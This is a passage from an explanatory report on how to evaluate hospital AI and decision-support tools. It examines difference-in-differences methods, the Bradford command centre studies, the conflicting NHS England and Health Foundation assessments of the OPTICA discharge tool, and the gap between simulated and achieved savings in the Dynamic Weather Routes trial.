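effect = (5.4 − 6.9) − (5.3 − 6.0) = −1.5 + 0.7 = −0.8 hours

Oakfield and Millbrook can have different waits, because a constant gap between them cancels out. The method needs parallel trends, which *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) defines as the average gap staying constant if nobody had adopted. Millbrook's waits were 0.9 hours longer than Oakfield's before the assistant, so the method assumes they would still have been 0.9 hours longer in month 18 without it.

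Evaluators can check whether the gap was steady before adoption. If it had been narrowing by 0.1 hours a month, it would have narrowed by another 0.7 hours over the seven months anyway, leaving only 0.1 hours to attribute to the assistant. *Beyond Parallel Trends* proposes projecting the gap's earlier path forward. That helps when the path is clear, but it assumes the gap would have kept changing as before, rather than stayed constant.

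Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* that a steady gap in the past can't prove that the gap would have stayed steady without the assistant. Regression to the mean can also break this assumption. If Millbrook adopted the assistant after an unlucky month and Oakfield had an ordinary one, Millbrook's recovery will look like a benefit.

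### When hospitals adopt at different dates

Adoption is often staggered. For example, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) evaluated the AI coding assistant Cursor, which open-source projects adopted at different times. The usual analysis, two-way fixed effects, is a regression that estimates one overall effect while allowing for differences between sites and between months. This estimate can be badly wrong if the effect changes over time.

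In this made-up example, waits would have stayed at 8 hours without the assistant. Hospital A adopts it in month 2 and hospital B in month 3. By then, hospital A's managers have become much better at using it.

| Hospital | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 off | 7 on | 4 on |
| B | 8 off | 8 off | 7 on |

The assistant shortens waits wherever managers use it, by an average of two hours, but the regression estimate is that it lengthens them by half an hour. From month 1 to month 2, the regression compares A with B and correctly gives an effect of −1 hour. From month 2 to month 3, it uses A as the comparison for B. B's wait falls by one hour and A's falls by three, so the apparent effect is −1 − (−3) = +2 hours. The regression averages −1 and +2 to give +0.5 hours.

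Newer methods compare adopters only with hospitals that haven't adopted yet. Here they would give the correct estimate of −1 hour for month 2 and no estimate for month 3, because every hospital has adopted by then.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to recalculate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. Switching to a newer difference-in-differences method reversed the sign in 12.0 to 14.9 per cent of comparisons, depending on the method. Many reversals were small estimates moving across zero, and Hull put the chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4 per cent. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, repeated the exercise on 355 results from 40 business papers and found reversals in 18.0 to 25.1 per cent of comparisons.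 Disagreement was more common where every site eventually adopted, as happens when a health service buys a tool for all its hospitals. Keeping some hospitals without the tool until the end of the study is therefore valuable even without randomisation.

The newer methods don't solve the problem of having few sites. In simulations by Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues, confidence intervals tended to be too narrow with 30 groups of patients, and most hospital evaluations have far fewer than 30 hospitals. In a Hawaiian payment scheme they also studied, 95 per cent of patients whose doctors joined in 2016 had a doctor in an urban area, compared with 70 per cent of patients whose doctors joined in 2017. Late adopters may therefore be a poor guide to what early adopters would have done without adopting. Late adopters may also start changing their work before the official date, while hospitals that never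 adopt may differ even more from early adopters.

### The command centre at Bradford

Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, opened a command centre in late 2019. Software from GE HealthCare uses the hospital's records to display free beds, emergency department queues, unfinished discharge tasks and patients who are getting worse. It also raises alerts, but staff still do most of the planning, so it does less than an assistant that recommends a bed. But its users include the people who assign patients to beds, and researchers compared the hospital's outcomes with those of a hospital that had not adopted it.

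The supplier's case study, GE HealthCare's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS FT Command Centre* (2024), reports large improvements.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National rank on the emergency care standard | 119th | 5th of 140 |
| Patients placed outside their proper ward, per day | 58 | 6 |
| Discharges by 4 pm | 35% | 54% |
| Patients with an expected discharge date on record | 67% | 92% |

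The fall in misplaced patients would be valuable if the command centre caused it. The share of patients with a recorded discharge date shows better record-keeping, which might or might not have sent anyone home sooner. Bradford's rank compares it with other hospitals, so a change that affected all of them equally wouldn't alter its rank. But the case study doesn't date the 119th place, and in the same document the chief operating officer recalls the hospital ranking "approximately 80th or 90th" when it was introducing the command centre. If 119th was an unusually bad result, part of the climb is regression to the mean.

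An independent team, McInerney, McCrorie and colleagues (2022), planned a stronger comparison in *Evaluating the safety and patient impacts of an artificial intelligence command centre*. They chose a control site in the same region that used the same electronic record system, so that influences they couldn't measure would affect both sites. They listed 27 possible outcomes, but the available data limited the analysis in *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) to three at Bradford and two at the control site, the Calderdale and Huddersfield hospitals. The table gives average weekly rates among emergency inpatients, with readmissions counted within 72 hours.

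| Period | Change at Bradford | Deaths, Bradford | Deaths, control | Readmissions, Bradford | Readmissions, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2018 | None (baseline) | 1.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| Jul 2018–Apr 2019 | Patient-flow programme | 1.1% | 2.9% | 6.8% | 2.9% |
| May–Nov 2019 | Displays introduced | 1.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Dec 2019–Apr 2021 | Centre live, training begins | 1.7% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
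| May–Aug 2021 | Training resumes | 1.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |

### Deaths and readmissions

The researchers fitted an interrupted time series model to each hospital's data and subtracted one result from the other. These are the estimates for the period after the centre went live, in percentage points with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Hospital | Deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Bradford | −1.3 (−1.8 to −0.7) | −2.0 (−3.0 to −1.0) |
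| Control | −1.3 (−2.4 to −0.2) | +3.6 (2.7 to 4.5) |
| Difference | 0.04 (−1.2 to 1.3) | −5.6 (−6.9 to −4.3) |

The −1.3 for deaths at Bradford is a coefficient that compares what happened with what the model projected after allowing for the earlier trend and the pandemic. It is not a fall in the recorded death rate, which rose from 1.5 to 1.7 per cent. The projection is fragile because the baseline lasted only six months and did not include an autumn. The control hospital had the same result without a command centre, so the −1.3 is not evidence that the centre saved lives.

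The difference of 0.04 also does not show that the centre had no effect. The interval extends more than a point in each direction, and only 1.5 per cent of Bradford's patients died in the baseline period, so the interval easily includes effects large enough to matter. It may even be too narrow, because a comparison with one hospital on each side cannot separate an effect of the command centre from the effect of anything else that affected only one of them.

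The raw rates are also inconclusive. Deaths rose by 0.2 points at Bradford and 1.0 at the control hospital, a difference of 0.8 points in Bradford's favour. But the control hospital's rate started more than twice as high. If Bradford's rate had risen by the same proportion, about 30 per cent, it would have reached 1.95 per cent, which reduces the apparent benefit to 0.25 points. When two hospitals start with such different rates, the estimated benefit depends on whether the evaluator expects parallel trends in percentage points or in proportions. Mebrahtu and colleagues also warn that the control hospital's high initial death rate might have led to a later fall, either by itself or because staff there acted on it.

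The result for readmissions favours Bradford by 5.6 points, but nearly two-thirds of that difference comes from a rise at the control hospital. The control hospital's recorded rate almost doubled in May 2019, before the pandemic and before Bradford's command centre went live. A jump that sudden could reflect a change in how the hospital recorded or organised return visits, although the study doesn't establish the cause. Crediting the whole difference to the command centre assumes that Bradford's readmissions would otherwise have jumped too.

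Bradford's readmission rate fell from 8.2 to 6.8 per cent in the first phase, before staff had any displays, and hardly changed afterwards. If the programme did reduce readmissions, the raw figures suggest that the reduction came from work done before the software was introduced.

### Waits, stays and missing records

*Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024), the full report to the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), also gives results for patient flow at Bradford. The table compares the baseline with the period after the centre went live.

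| Measure | Baseline (hours) | Centre live (hours) | Raw change | Adjusted change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay, emergency inpatients | 77.2 | 96.7 | +19.5 | −1.7 (−10.3 to 6.9) |
| Wait for treatment in the emergency department | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.1) |

In the raw comparison, stays lengthened by most of a day (first row) and waits fell by 40 per cent (second row), but the comparison includes the pandemic, so it can't show that the command centre caused either change. After adjustment, neither change is statistically significant, and the interval for length of stay is far too wide to rule out a saving of an hour or two per patient.

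*The impact of hospital command centre on patient flow and data quality* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) breaks emergency visits into stages. After the centre went live, the time from arrival to assessment fell by 9.7 minutes, but the time from treatment to the end of the consultation rose by 53.4 minutes. These figures equal the differences between the averages in the NIHR report, unadjusted for trends or the pandemic, so they are weak evidence of either a benefit or a harm.

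The records also became less complete. The share of emergency visits with no treatment date rose from 34 per cent in the baseline to 54 per cent after the centre went live, and passed 75 per cent in late 2020. An evaluator can't calculate the wait for treatment without that date, so the average after the change covers less than half of the visits. If staff skipped the entry mainly when they were busy, the longest waits would be missing.

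The command centre could also have affected record-keeping directly. Johnson and colleagues heard that some ward staff might delay updating a record because the central team would respond to the update by sending another patient. The records could then show a bed as occupied after it had been vacated. Evaluators could check for this by comparing a sample of entries with an independent source, such as porters' logs.

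### Software, training or reorganisation?

At Bradford, the patient-flow programme began in July 2018, the displays followed in May 2019, and the centre went live in December 2019, the same day hospital-wide training began. Some staff suggested that the team had already moved into one room before the displays arrived. An estimate for the period after December 2019 therefore combines the effects of the software, the training and a new way of organising staff.

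The researchers tried to isolate the software's effect with a second model that included only two changes, the introduction of the displays and the centre going live. They found no significant effect on any safety outcome. For deaths after the centre went live, the estimate was −0.3 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 0.4.

This model moved the first ten months of the patient-flow programme into the baseline, so any improvement from that period no longer counted as an effect. The training and the reorganisation remained in the data. The longer baseline has the advantage of covering a full year, but the model still can't separate the effects of two changes that started on the same day. It also treated the software's effect as immediate, although staff may have needed months to learn to use it.

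The pandemic made the centre's effect harder to estimate. The researchers dated the pandemic period from March 2020, when the centre had been live for only three months, so 14 of the 17 months in the "centre live" period fell within it. The models included terms for the pandemic, but only those first three months provided data on the live centre without it.

The comparison with the control hospital also weakened over time. Johnson and colleagues learned late in the study that the control hospital's managers had visited Bradford and copied parts of the command centre during the pandemic. If the command centre approach works, this copying would bias the comparison towards finding no difference. In the earlier example, if Oakfield copied half of what Millbrook did and saved 0.4 hours as a result, the estimated effect of Millbrook's assistant would shrink from −0.8 to −0.4 hours.

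Staff at Bradford thought the command centre had worked well, especially during the pandemic, and the control hospital's decision to copy it suggests that managers there expected it to help. These opinions don't measure the benefit. Staff also attributed the gains more to how they had adapted their work than to the technology. One manager saw a benefit in "just putting those people in the same room together", which the hospital could have done without buying software.

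The supplier's figures don't strictly contradict the independent results, because the independent data end in August 2021, while the case study describes the hospital in about 2024 and mostly uses different measures. The command centre may have become more useful as staff gained experience, but the later figures can't show this because they have no comparison hospital.

Separating the software from the reorganisation would take hospitals that had only one of them. Suppose four similar groups of hospitals had these average waits:

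| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Without reorganisation | 6.0 hours | 5.8 hours |
| With reorganisation | 5.5 hours | 5.0 hours |

The whole package saves an hour, but the software saves only 12 minutes in hospitals that haven't reorganised and 30 minutes in those that have. Millbrook set 30 minutes as the smallest improvement worth paying for, so in this example it should buy the software only if it also reorganises.

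Millbrook has no other hospitals to compare itself with, so it could reorganise first, work that way for at least a year, and then switch on the software in a month with no other planned changes. The period before the switch would be the baseline for measuring the effect of the software alone. The hospital should record the date of each change as it happens. The Bradford researchers arrived after the centre had opened and had to reconstruct its timeline partly from what staff remembered.

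## Why do assessments of the NHS discharge tool OPTICA disagree?

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, reports that delay days fell by about 14 per cent after hospitals adopted OPTICA, a tool for planning discharges. The Health Foundation, an independent charity, compared hospitals with and without the tool and found no meaningful difference. Both calculations could be correct, because the two organisations counted different patients, measured delay differently and made different comparisons.

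OPTICA (Optimised Patient Tracking and Intelligent Choices Application) draws on hospital and social care records to list patients who are ready to leave or have discharge tasks outstanding. A coordinator might see that a patient is waiting for a care assessment and chase it. The tool runs on the Federated Data Platform, software from the US company Palantir that brings NHS records together. Koopman's City AM article *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to 'no improvement'* (2026) calls OPTICA an "AI tool", but NHS England's *Discharge planning (OPTICA)* describes "real-time tracking and task management". OPTICA therefore resembles the displays at Bradford more than Kettering's bed-ranking prototype, in that it mainly shows a discharge team what remains to be done and the team works out the plan.

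### What NHS England published

NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) gives these figures for OPTICA and other products on the platform, as updated in June.

| Product | Published figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OPTICA | 348,084 patients discharged "with the help of OPTICA" | Usage count |
| OPTICA | Delay days down 13.58% for stays over 7 days | Before-and-after |
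| OPTICA | Delay days down 13.82% for stays over 14 days | Before-and-after |
| OPTICA | Delay days down 15.25% for stays of 21 days or more | Before-and-after |
| Theatre scheduling | 111,589 additional patients treated | Before-and-after |
| Waiting-list checks | 993,477 people removed from the list | Usage count |
| Cancer tracking | 6.8% average improvement on a diagnosis target, at two trusts | Before-and-after |

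NHS England states that it "cannot draw conclusions about cause and effect" from the before-and-after figures because it has not controlled for other variables. The three OPTICA percentages also cover overlapping groups of patients. A patient who stays 25 days belongs to all three groups, so the percentages are not independent evidence.

According to NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information*, a patient counts as discharged with OPTICA's help if the tool held at least one task for that patient at discharge. This includes patients who would have gone home at the same time anyway. NHS England's *Request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2026) breaks down an earlier total of 297,943 patients by trust (an organisation that runs one or more NHS hospitals). Four trusts supplied almost half of the total. By December 2025 Liverpool had 49,048 such discharges,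 while James Paget had only 180, although it had adopted the tool in November 2024. These counts show where staff use OPTICA heavily, but not whether anyone left sooner.

The delay-day figures do concern an outcome. For each trust, NHS England calculates

percentage change = (average delay days after ÷ average delay days before − 1) × 100

The "before" period is the 12 months up to the adoption date, which NHS England sets 90 days after the tool goes live, so the baseline includes three months in which staff were already using OPTICA. This would hide part of the benefit if the tool helped immediately. It would make the baseline look too bad, and the later improvement too large, if staff struggled with the tool at first.

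The "after" period is the latest 12 months, which may begin long after adoption. Liverpool adopted OPTICA on 1 August 2023. With data up to March 2026, its two periods would run from August 2022 to July 2023 and from April 2025 to March 2026, so their midpoints are two years and eight months apart. If delay days had been falling by 5 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to OPTICA, they would have fallen by 13 per cent between those midpoints.

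Four trusts adopted OPTICA in October or November 2025, so by March 2026 most of their post-adoption data came from winter, while the baseline covered a full year. Including these trusts could make OPTICA look worse than it is.

The theatre figure also counts any growth in the number of patients treated as a gain from the software. NHS England multiplies a trust's average weekly number of patients before adoption by the number of weeks since, then subtracts the result from the number treated. A hospital that treated 200 patients a week before and 205 afterwards would be credited with 500 "additional" patients after 100 weeks, even if hospitals without the software had grown just as fast. In the earlier trust-level data, 13 of 41 trusts had treated fewer patients than their baseline rates would have produced. These differences don't prove that the software harmed those 13 trusts or helped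 the other 28.

### The Health Foundation's comparison

In a letter to the statistics regulator dated 22 July 2026, the Health Foundation (2026) reported its analysis of trends in delayed discharge, which used public data and a list of OPTICA trusts that NHS England had supplied in confidence. Trusts with and without the tool had very similar levels of delay, and their trends did not differ. The OPTICA trusts had been improving gradually before adoption and continued to improve at broadly the same rate afterwards.

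That last finding could explain why the headline results differ. If delays at these trusts were already falling, a before-and-after comparison would show a reduction, while an analysis of trends would find no effect. The Health Foundation's comparison is better evidence of OPTICA's effect because it accounts for changes that affected both groups of trusts.

The analysis still has limits. The Health Foundation calls it a "descriptive analysis", and the letter gives no confidence intervals, so a small benefit could be compatible with "no meaningful difference". An average over all adopters also includes trusts that hardly used OPTICA. Some trusts without OPTICA may have had other discharge software, in which case the analysis compared OPTICA with those products as well as with whiteboards and phone calls. The Health Foundation says its findings are not a criticism of the tool, which staff may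 value for other reasons. For example, NHS England's *New data-led solution reduces delays to patient discharges* credits OPTICA with freeing about 9.5 hours of clinical staff time a week at one trust, which would be possible even if no patient left earlier.

The two sides disagree most sharply about South Tyneside and Sunderland. NHS England's *Digital technology supporting faster discharge in the North East* reports a 37 per cent fall in monthly delay days among long-stay patients there. The Health Foundation found a marked deterioration after adoption.

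The 37 per cent figure comes from data for February 2023 to February 2024, but the trust adopted OPTICA on 20 December 2023, so the data cover only about ten weeks after adoption. The trust also changed its ward routines so that staff discussed discharge earlier, and brought a team of hospital and social care staff back to the wards. Its leaders had started all this because too many patients were staying longer than necessary, so some of the improvement may have been regression to the mean. An early fall followed by a longer deterioration would fit both accounts, but even then neither would isolate the effect of the software.

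### NHS England's unpublished reply

Koopman describes an internal report that NHS England prepared in late 2025 in response to the Health Foundation. Among long-stay patients, delay days fell by 14.1 to 14.9 per cent at trusts using OPTICA and rose by 2.9 to 3.5 per cent at other trusts. Subtracting one change from the other, as in difference-in-differences, gives an apparent benefit of about 17 or 18 percentage points.

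This is a much better argument than the published figures, because a nationwide fall in delays can't explain it. But it depends on which months NHS England compared at trusts that never adopted OPTICA. Those trusts have no adoption date, so an analyst has to assign one. In this made-up example, OPTICA has no effect and every trust has the same number of delay days.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
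|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay days per week | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,030 |

Suppose the adopters started using OPTICA at the beginning of 2024. Their baseline is 2023, and by 2025 their delay days have fallen by 14 per cent. If the analyst gives the other trusts a notional start date at the beginning of 2023, their baseline is 2022 and their delay days have risen by 3 per cent. The analyst would then find a benefit of 17 percentage points that comes entirely from the choice of dates. Comparing both groups over the same months would correctly show no difference.

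NHS England may well have avoided this mistake, but outsiders can't check because it has not published the report. They also can't check whether trusts that adopted OPTICA were already improving faster than other trusts for long-stay patients. The Health Foundation found no such difference in trend, but its analysis covered a wider group of patients.

### Long-stay patients or all patients?

NHS England's main objection is that the Health Foundation included short stays, for which OPTICA is not mainly intended. The UK Statistics Authority's *FOI reference* (2026) summarises NHS England's account of the differences. The Health Foundation counted patients from day 0 and NHS England from day 7. The Health Foundation also measured the number of bed-days occupied by delayed patients, while NHS England counted delay days.

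The choice of patients probably explains only some of the disagreement. Including patients whom a tool can't help dilutes its measured effect. If long stays accounted for 70 per cent of all delay days, and those days fell by 14 per cent while other delays did not change, the total would fall by 9.8 per cent. A descriptive analysis might miss a fall of that size if delays vary greatly between trusts. But for dilution alone to shrink 14 per cent to 2 per cent, long stays would have to account for only a seventh of all delay days. That seems unlikely, because a patient delayed for three weeks adds 21 times as many delay days as a patient delayed for one day.

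The difference in measures should matter less, because daily counts of beds occupied by patients who are fit to leave add up over a year to that year's delay days. The two measures can differ if, for instance, one is a share of all beds, or if one records a patient's whole delay only at discharge.

Restricting the analysis to long stays can also distort the results, because OPTICA could change which patients are in that group. Suppose a patient would have stayed eight days, four of them after being declared fit to leave, and the tool gets the patient home two days earlier. A six-day stay doesn't count as long, so all four delay days disappear from the long-stay total, and the tool appears to have saved four days instead of two. The average delay per long-stay patient could rise, however, because patients with short delays would leave the group and those with long delays would remain.

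Using all patients for the main result and reporting long stays separately would be safer. An evaluator could also define a group that OPTICA is meant to help by facts known at admission, which the tool can't change, such as age and whether the patient already receives care at home. NHS England sets no minimum stay when it counts usage, which makes it harder to argue that short stays are irrelevant.

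### Why the 28 per cent figure is weaker

The internal report also gives a 28 per cent reduction in delay days for patients managed directly in OPTICA. This may not be the tool's effect on those patients, because staff decide whose tasks to enter. No patients were managed in OPTICA before adoption, so the comparison has to use some other group.

Suppose Millbrook has 100 patients who are fit to leave. Eighty need only simple arrangements and are each delayed five days, and the other 20 need a care-home place and are each delayed 20 days. The average delay is eight days. Millbrook then adopts OPTICA, which changes nobody's delay, and staff enter tasks for 60 of the patients.

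| Patients | Simple arrangements | Care-home place | Average delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed in OPTICA | 57 | 3 | 5.75 |
| Not managed in OPTICA | 23 | 17 | 11.4 |
| All | 80 | 20 | 8.0 |

Selection could make delays among the OPTICA patients 28 per cent lower than the old average even if nobody left sooner. It could also make the tool look worse than it is, because staff might concentrate on the most difficult patients, and a patient who stays for weeks gives them more chances to record a task. Without knowing how staff chose patients, we can't tell whether 28 per cent overstates or understates the tool's effect.

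Even a fair estimate for these patients could overstate the benefit to the hospital. If coordinators use OPTICA to secure scarce care-home places for the patients on its list, other patients may wait longer. The trust-wide figure includes both groups, so it is a better guide for hospitals deciding whether to adopt the tool.

NHS England could partly test the 28 per cent figure by publishing the share of delay days that belonged to OPTICA patients before adoption, identifying those patients by a rule that doesn't depend on staff choices. If other patients were unaffected, OPTICA patients would need to have accounted for half of all delay days for a 28 per cent fall in their delays to produce a 14 per cent fall overall.

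### The regulator's findings

NHS England added its warning about cause and effect to the methods page on 6 June 2026. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks how public bodies present statistics, welcomed the addition in *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026), published on 22 July. The regulator reported that NHS England had also agreed to put the warning on the main benefits page, prepare a schedule for publishing results for each trust, consider using control groups, and make clear that trusts write their own case studies, which NHS England does not verify.

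In a later reply to the charity, *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking* (2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation said it had told NHS England that the contrasting claims were creating "a confused picture" for the public. The regulator did not decide which analysis was right. The UK Statistics Authority, of which the regulator is part, confirmed that the regulator had done no quantitative analysis of its own.

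### Hospitals listed as benefiting

A separate dispute concerns how many trusts use the wider platform. In June 2026 NHS England counted 137 trusts as reporting benefits from it, but only 25 as benefiting from OPTICA. Medact, a medical charity that campaigns against Palantir's role in the NHS, sent freedom-of-information requests to hospital trusts and shared the replies with the Guardian. Stanciuc (2026), in *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting*, reports that 29 of the trusts listed as benefiting said that the platform was not live or that they used none of its applications.

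NHS England replied that its list included trusts using the platform for back-office data work. It counted Torbay and South Devon as live because systems for submitting data were in place, although the trust said it was not using the platform operationally. The two sides disagreed partly because they defined "use" differently.

The replies may not be a complete record either. University Hospitals of North Midlands said the platform was not live there and the trust did not intend to introduce it. Yet NHS England's earlier trust-level data attributed to the trust 5,940 requests to remove patients from outpatient waiting lists. Someone there may have used the product in the past or under another name, but the discrepancy is a good reason to check replies against the software's logs.

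NHS England counts a trust as benefiting from OPTICA if staff use it and it has contributed to at least one of the listed benefit measures. One of those measures is the number of patients discharged with a task in the tool, so a trust could apparently qualify through use alone, even if its delays had risen.

Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list*, reports that NHS England removed the list of 137 trusts in November and that the regulator was examining its claims about usage. The episode doesn't show whether OPTICA works in the trusts that use it.

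### Imperial's evaluation plan

NHS England has commissioned an independent evaluation. Imperial College London's *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* sets out a draft plan, which starts with OPTICA and the theatre-scheduling product.

The evaluators will begin with a logic model, a diagram of how a product is supposed to lead to its intended results. For OPTICA, the diagram might run from a visible task list, to staff completing overdue tasks sooner, to patients leaving sooner. The evaluators will use the model to choose outcomes, with help from NHS England, product owners and hospital staff. People responsible for a product might favour measures it is likely to do well on, so it matters that the team will commit to its outcomes and methods in a written plan before analysing any results.

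For each trust with enough data, the team will fit an interrupted time series around the date of deployment. Where public data allow, it will also compare the trust with others that have not deployed the product. The team will choose these by propensity score, the estimated probability that a trust with certain characteristics would have adopted the product. Matching on this score should produce groups that are similar in size, digital systems and other recorded features, but it can't account for unrecorded ones, such as a new manager's determination to reduce delays.

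The team then intends to pool the results, giving more weight to more precise estimates. In the simplest method, each estimate's weight is 1 ÷ (standard error)², where the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's random error. Here is a made-up example with three trusts.

| Trust | Change in delay days | Standard error (points) | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10% | 5 | 11% |
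| B | −2% | 2 | 71% |
| C | +4% | 4 | 18% |

The pooled change is −1.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.1 to +1.5. Trust A's impressive result has little influence because it is so uncertain. This method assumes that the true effect is the same at every trust. If it varies, analysts usually allow for this, which gives more weight to trusts with less precise results and normally widens the interval. Imperial plans to examine why results differ between trusts, and will include some where the rollout was slow so that the sample doesn't consist only of successes.

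The evaluators will treat usage as a measure of how intensively a trust adopted the product, not as a benefit. They may test whether heavier use goes with larger improvements. Such a link would support a causal explanation, but it could also arise because well-staffed wards both record more tasks and discharge patients faster. Where no outside comparison is available, they propose comparing high-use and low-use specialties within the same trust. This comparison would be weaker for OPTICA because patients from both groups may be waiting for the same care-home places.

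The final report is due in April 2029, a month after the supplier's contract ends, according to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026). The search for a replacement begins well before then, in late 2027, according to Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026).

### An analysis that could settle the dispute

Much of this work could start now, because trust-level data on discharge delays are public and NHS England released the adoption dates in June 2026. For each adopter, an analyst would take at least a year of data before OPTICA went live and a year after, and compare the trust over the same months with similar trusts that had not gone live by the end of that period. The analyst would treat the first three months of use separately and exclude them from the baseline.

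The main outcome would be total delay days among all patients, relative to admissions, with long stays reported separately. If OPTICA's estimated effect were similar for all patients and for long-stay patients, the argument about day 0 and day 7 would be settled. The evaluation should also check total length of stay, because OPTICA might change when staff declare patients fit to leave. The confidence interval would have to treat trusts, not patients, as the independent units.

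Splitting the delays by cause would make the test stricter. Nuffield Trust's *Delayed discharges from hospital* reports that lack of capacity, such as an unavailable care placement, was the leading cause of delay from January to August 2026. It affected nearly 3,740 patients a week who had been in hospital for at least seven days. A tracking tool can't create a care-home place, but it could speed up assessments and referrals, so if OPTICA works as intended, delays from paperwork should fall more than delays from lack of capacity. If both fall equally, some other change, such as extra social care funding, is a more likely explanation.

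A clear fall that begins around each trust's start date and does not appear at comparison trusts would support NHS England's assessment. A pooled interval from a 3 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise would support the Health Foundation's. An interval from a 20 per cent fall to a 10 per cent rise would leave the question open.

Comparing trusts with and without OPTICA will become harder as more adopt it. Calderdale and Huddersfield, the control site in the Bradford study, adopted it in October 2025. Cambridge University Hospitals notes that national planning rules require all acute, community and mental health providers to use the platform that offers OPTICA free to trusts. Imperial's plan describes randomisation as "neither feasible nor appropriate". That is true for trusts that already have the tool, but less clearly true for those still waiting. If NHS England can't introduce OPTICA everywhere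 at once, it could choose at random which of the trusts that are ready for it go first. The others would provide a fair comparison until they received it.

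## Can logs, simulations and replays show what would have happened?

Comparing a hospital that uses the assistant with other hospitals takes a year or more of data, but a simulation can give Millbrook a figure within days. The hospital takes last winter's records, works out which bed the assistant would have suggested for each patient, assumes that managers followed every suggestion, and adds up the hours saved.

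If the records date from before adoption, they contain the unaided outcome, so the simulation only has to estimate the assisted one. It assumes that managers accept each suggestion, that staff carry it out immediately, and that moving one patient doesn't delay another. Its estimate of the benefit can be too high or too low. The simulation of just-in-time beds in Boston, for example, overestimated the fall in idle time and underestimated the fall in emergency patients' waits.

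Multiplying the total by an acceptance rate doesn't solve the first problem, because managers accept some suggestions more often than others. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) models an operator who follows a suggestion with some probability and otherwise makes their usual choice. It describes as plausible that operators more often follow suggestions close to that choice. In this made-up example, Millbrook's managers behave that way.

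| Suggested bed | Suggestions | Hours saved if followed | Chance of following | Simulated saving | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the manager's choice | 70 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Similar to it | 20 | 1 | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| Very different | 10 | 5 | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| All | 100 | | 83% | 70 | 17 |

The simulated gain is 70 bed-hours. Multiplying that by the overall acceptance rate gives 58, still more than three times the 17 that Millbrook would gain. The example also shows that the best decision can be poor advice. Showing a manager a very different bed saves 0.5 hours on average, because the manager usually ignores it, while showing a similar bed saves 0.6 hours.

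### Potential and achieved savings at American Airlines

NASA and American Airlines measured the gap between potential and achieved savings in a long trial of a planning assistant called Dynamic Weather Routes. Airlines plan routes an hour or two before take-off, with wide detours around forecast storms. The tool checks flights in the air and proposes a shorter route if the weather now allows one, normally when it would save at least five minutes. A coordinator at the airline reviews the proposal and takes it to the flight's dispatcher. If the dispatcher agrees, the pilot can request the new route, and an air traffic controller decides whether to approve it.

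*Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier laboratory test on 14 hours of archived traffic from five stormy days. The test found that 171 flights could have saved about 10 minutes per flight. The American Airlines trial began in July 2012 in the airspace around Fort Worth, Texas. *Dynamic Weather Routes* (McNally, 2013), a talk on the trial's first 15 months, gives these totals.

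| Stage | Flights | Minutes saved or on offer | Share of minutes proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool proposes a route | 6,112 | 38,882 | 100% |
| Staff evaluate it | 1,361 | 8,145 | 21% |
| Staff accept it | 808 | 4,403 | 11% |
| Researchers credit the tool with a saving | 260 | 1,241 | 3% |

The largest loss came at the start, because staff were too busy to look at most proposals. Others failed because they crossed streams of arriving aircraft or needed agreement between control centres. Delay also reduced the savings, because the longer an aircraft follows its detour, the less of it is left to avoid. *Integration of Dynamic Weather Routes Automation with Air/Ground Data Communications* (McNally, Gong and Sahlman) examined 44 flights that controllers rerouted after the airline had accepted a proposal to save at least ten minutes. On average, controllers issued the new route 11.9 minutes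 after the airline accepted.

Different people also rejected proposals for different reasons. Evans, Sridhar and McNally, in *Improving Operational Acceptability of Dynamic Weather Routes*, found signs that controllers preferred routes that aircraft often fly, while dispatchers seemed to care less about this. A realistic simulation would therefore need to model each person's response separately.

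From January 2013 to September 2014, the tool proposed savings of 62,899 minutes, and the researchers credited it with 3,290, or 5 per cent. By the end of 2014 the credited total had reached 3,949 minutes, according to Lee, Gong and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Weather Routes*. McNally and colleagues estimated what might happen if digital messages let the airline send every proposal to the pilots. They assumed that dispatchers would still accept 62 per cent and that 37 per cent of the accepted savings would materialise:

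62,899 × 0.62 × 0.37 = 14,429 minutes

This is far more realistic than counting all 62,899 minutes. But it assumes that the proposals nobody evaluated were as good as the ones staff chose to evaluate, and that controllers would approve the same share of requests if they received several times as many. McNally and colleagues expected approvals to rise because digital messages would reduce controllers' workload, but the trial did not test this.

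The value of a saved minute is uncertain too. The 2013 evaluation priced it at $168 and the later paper at $75, so the 3,290 minutes could be worth $553,000 or $247,000.

### Savings that would have happened anyway

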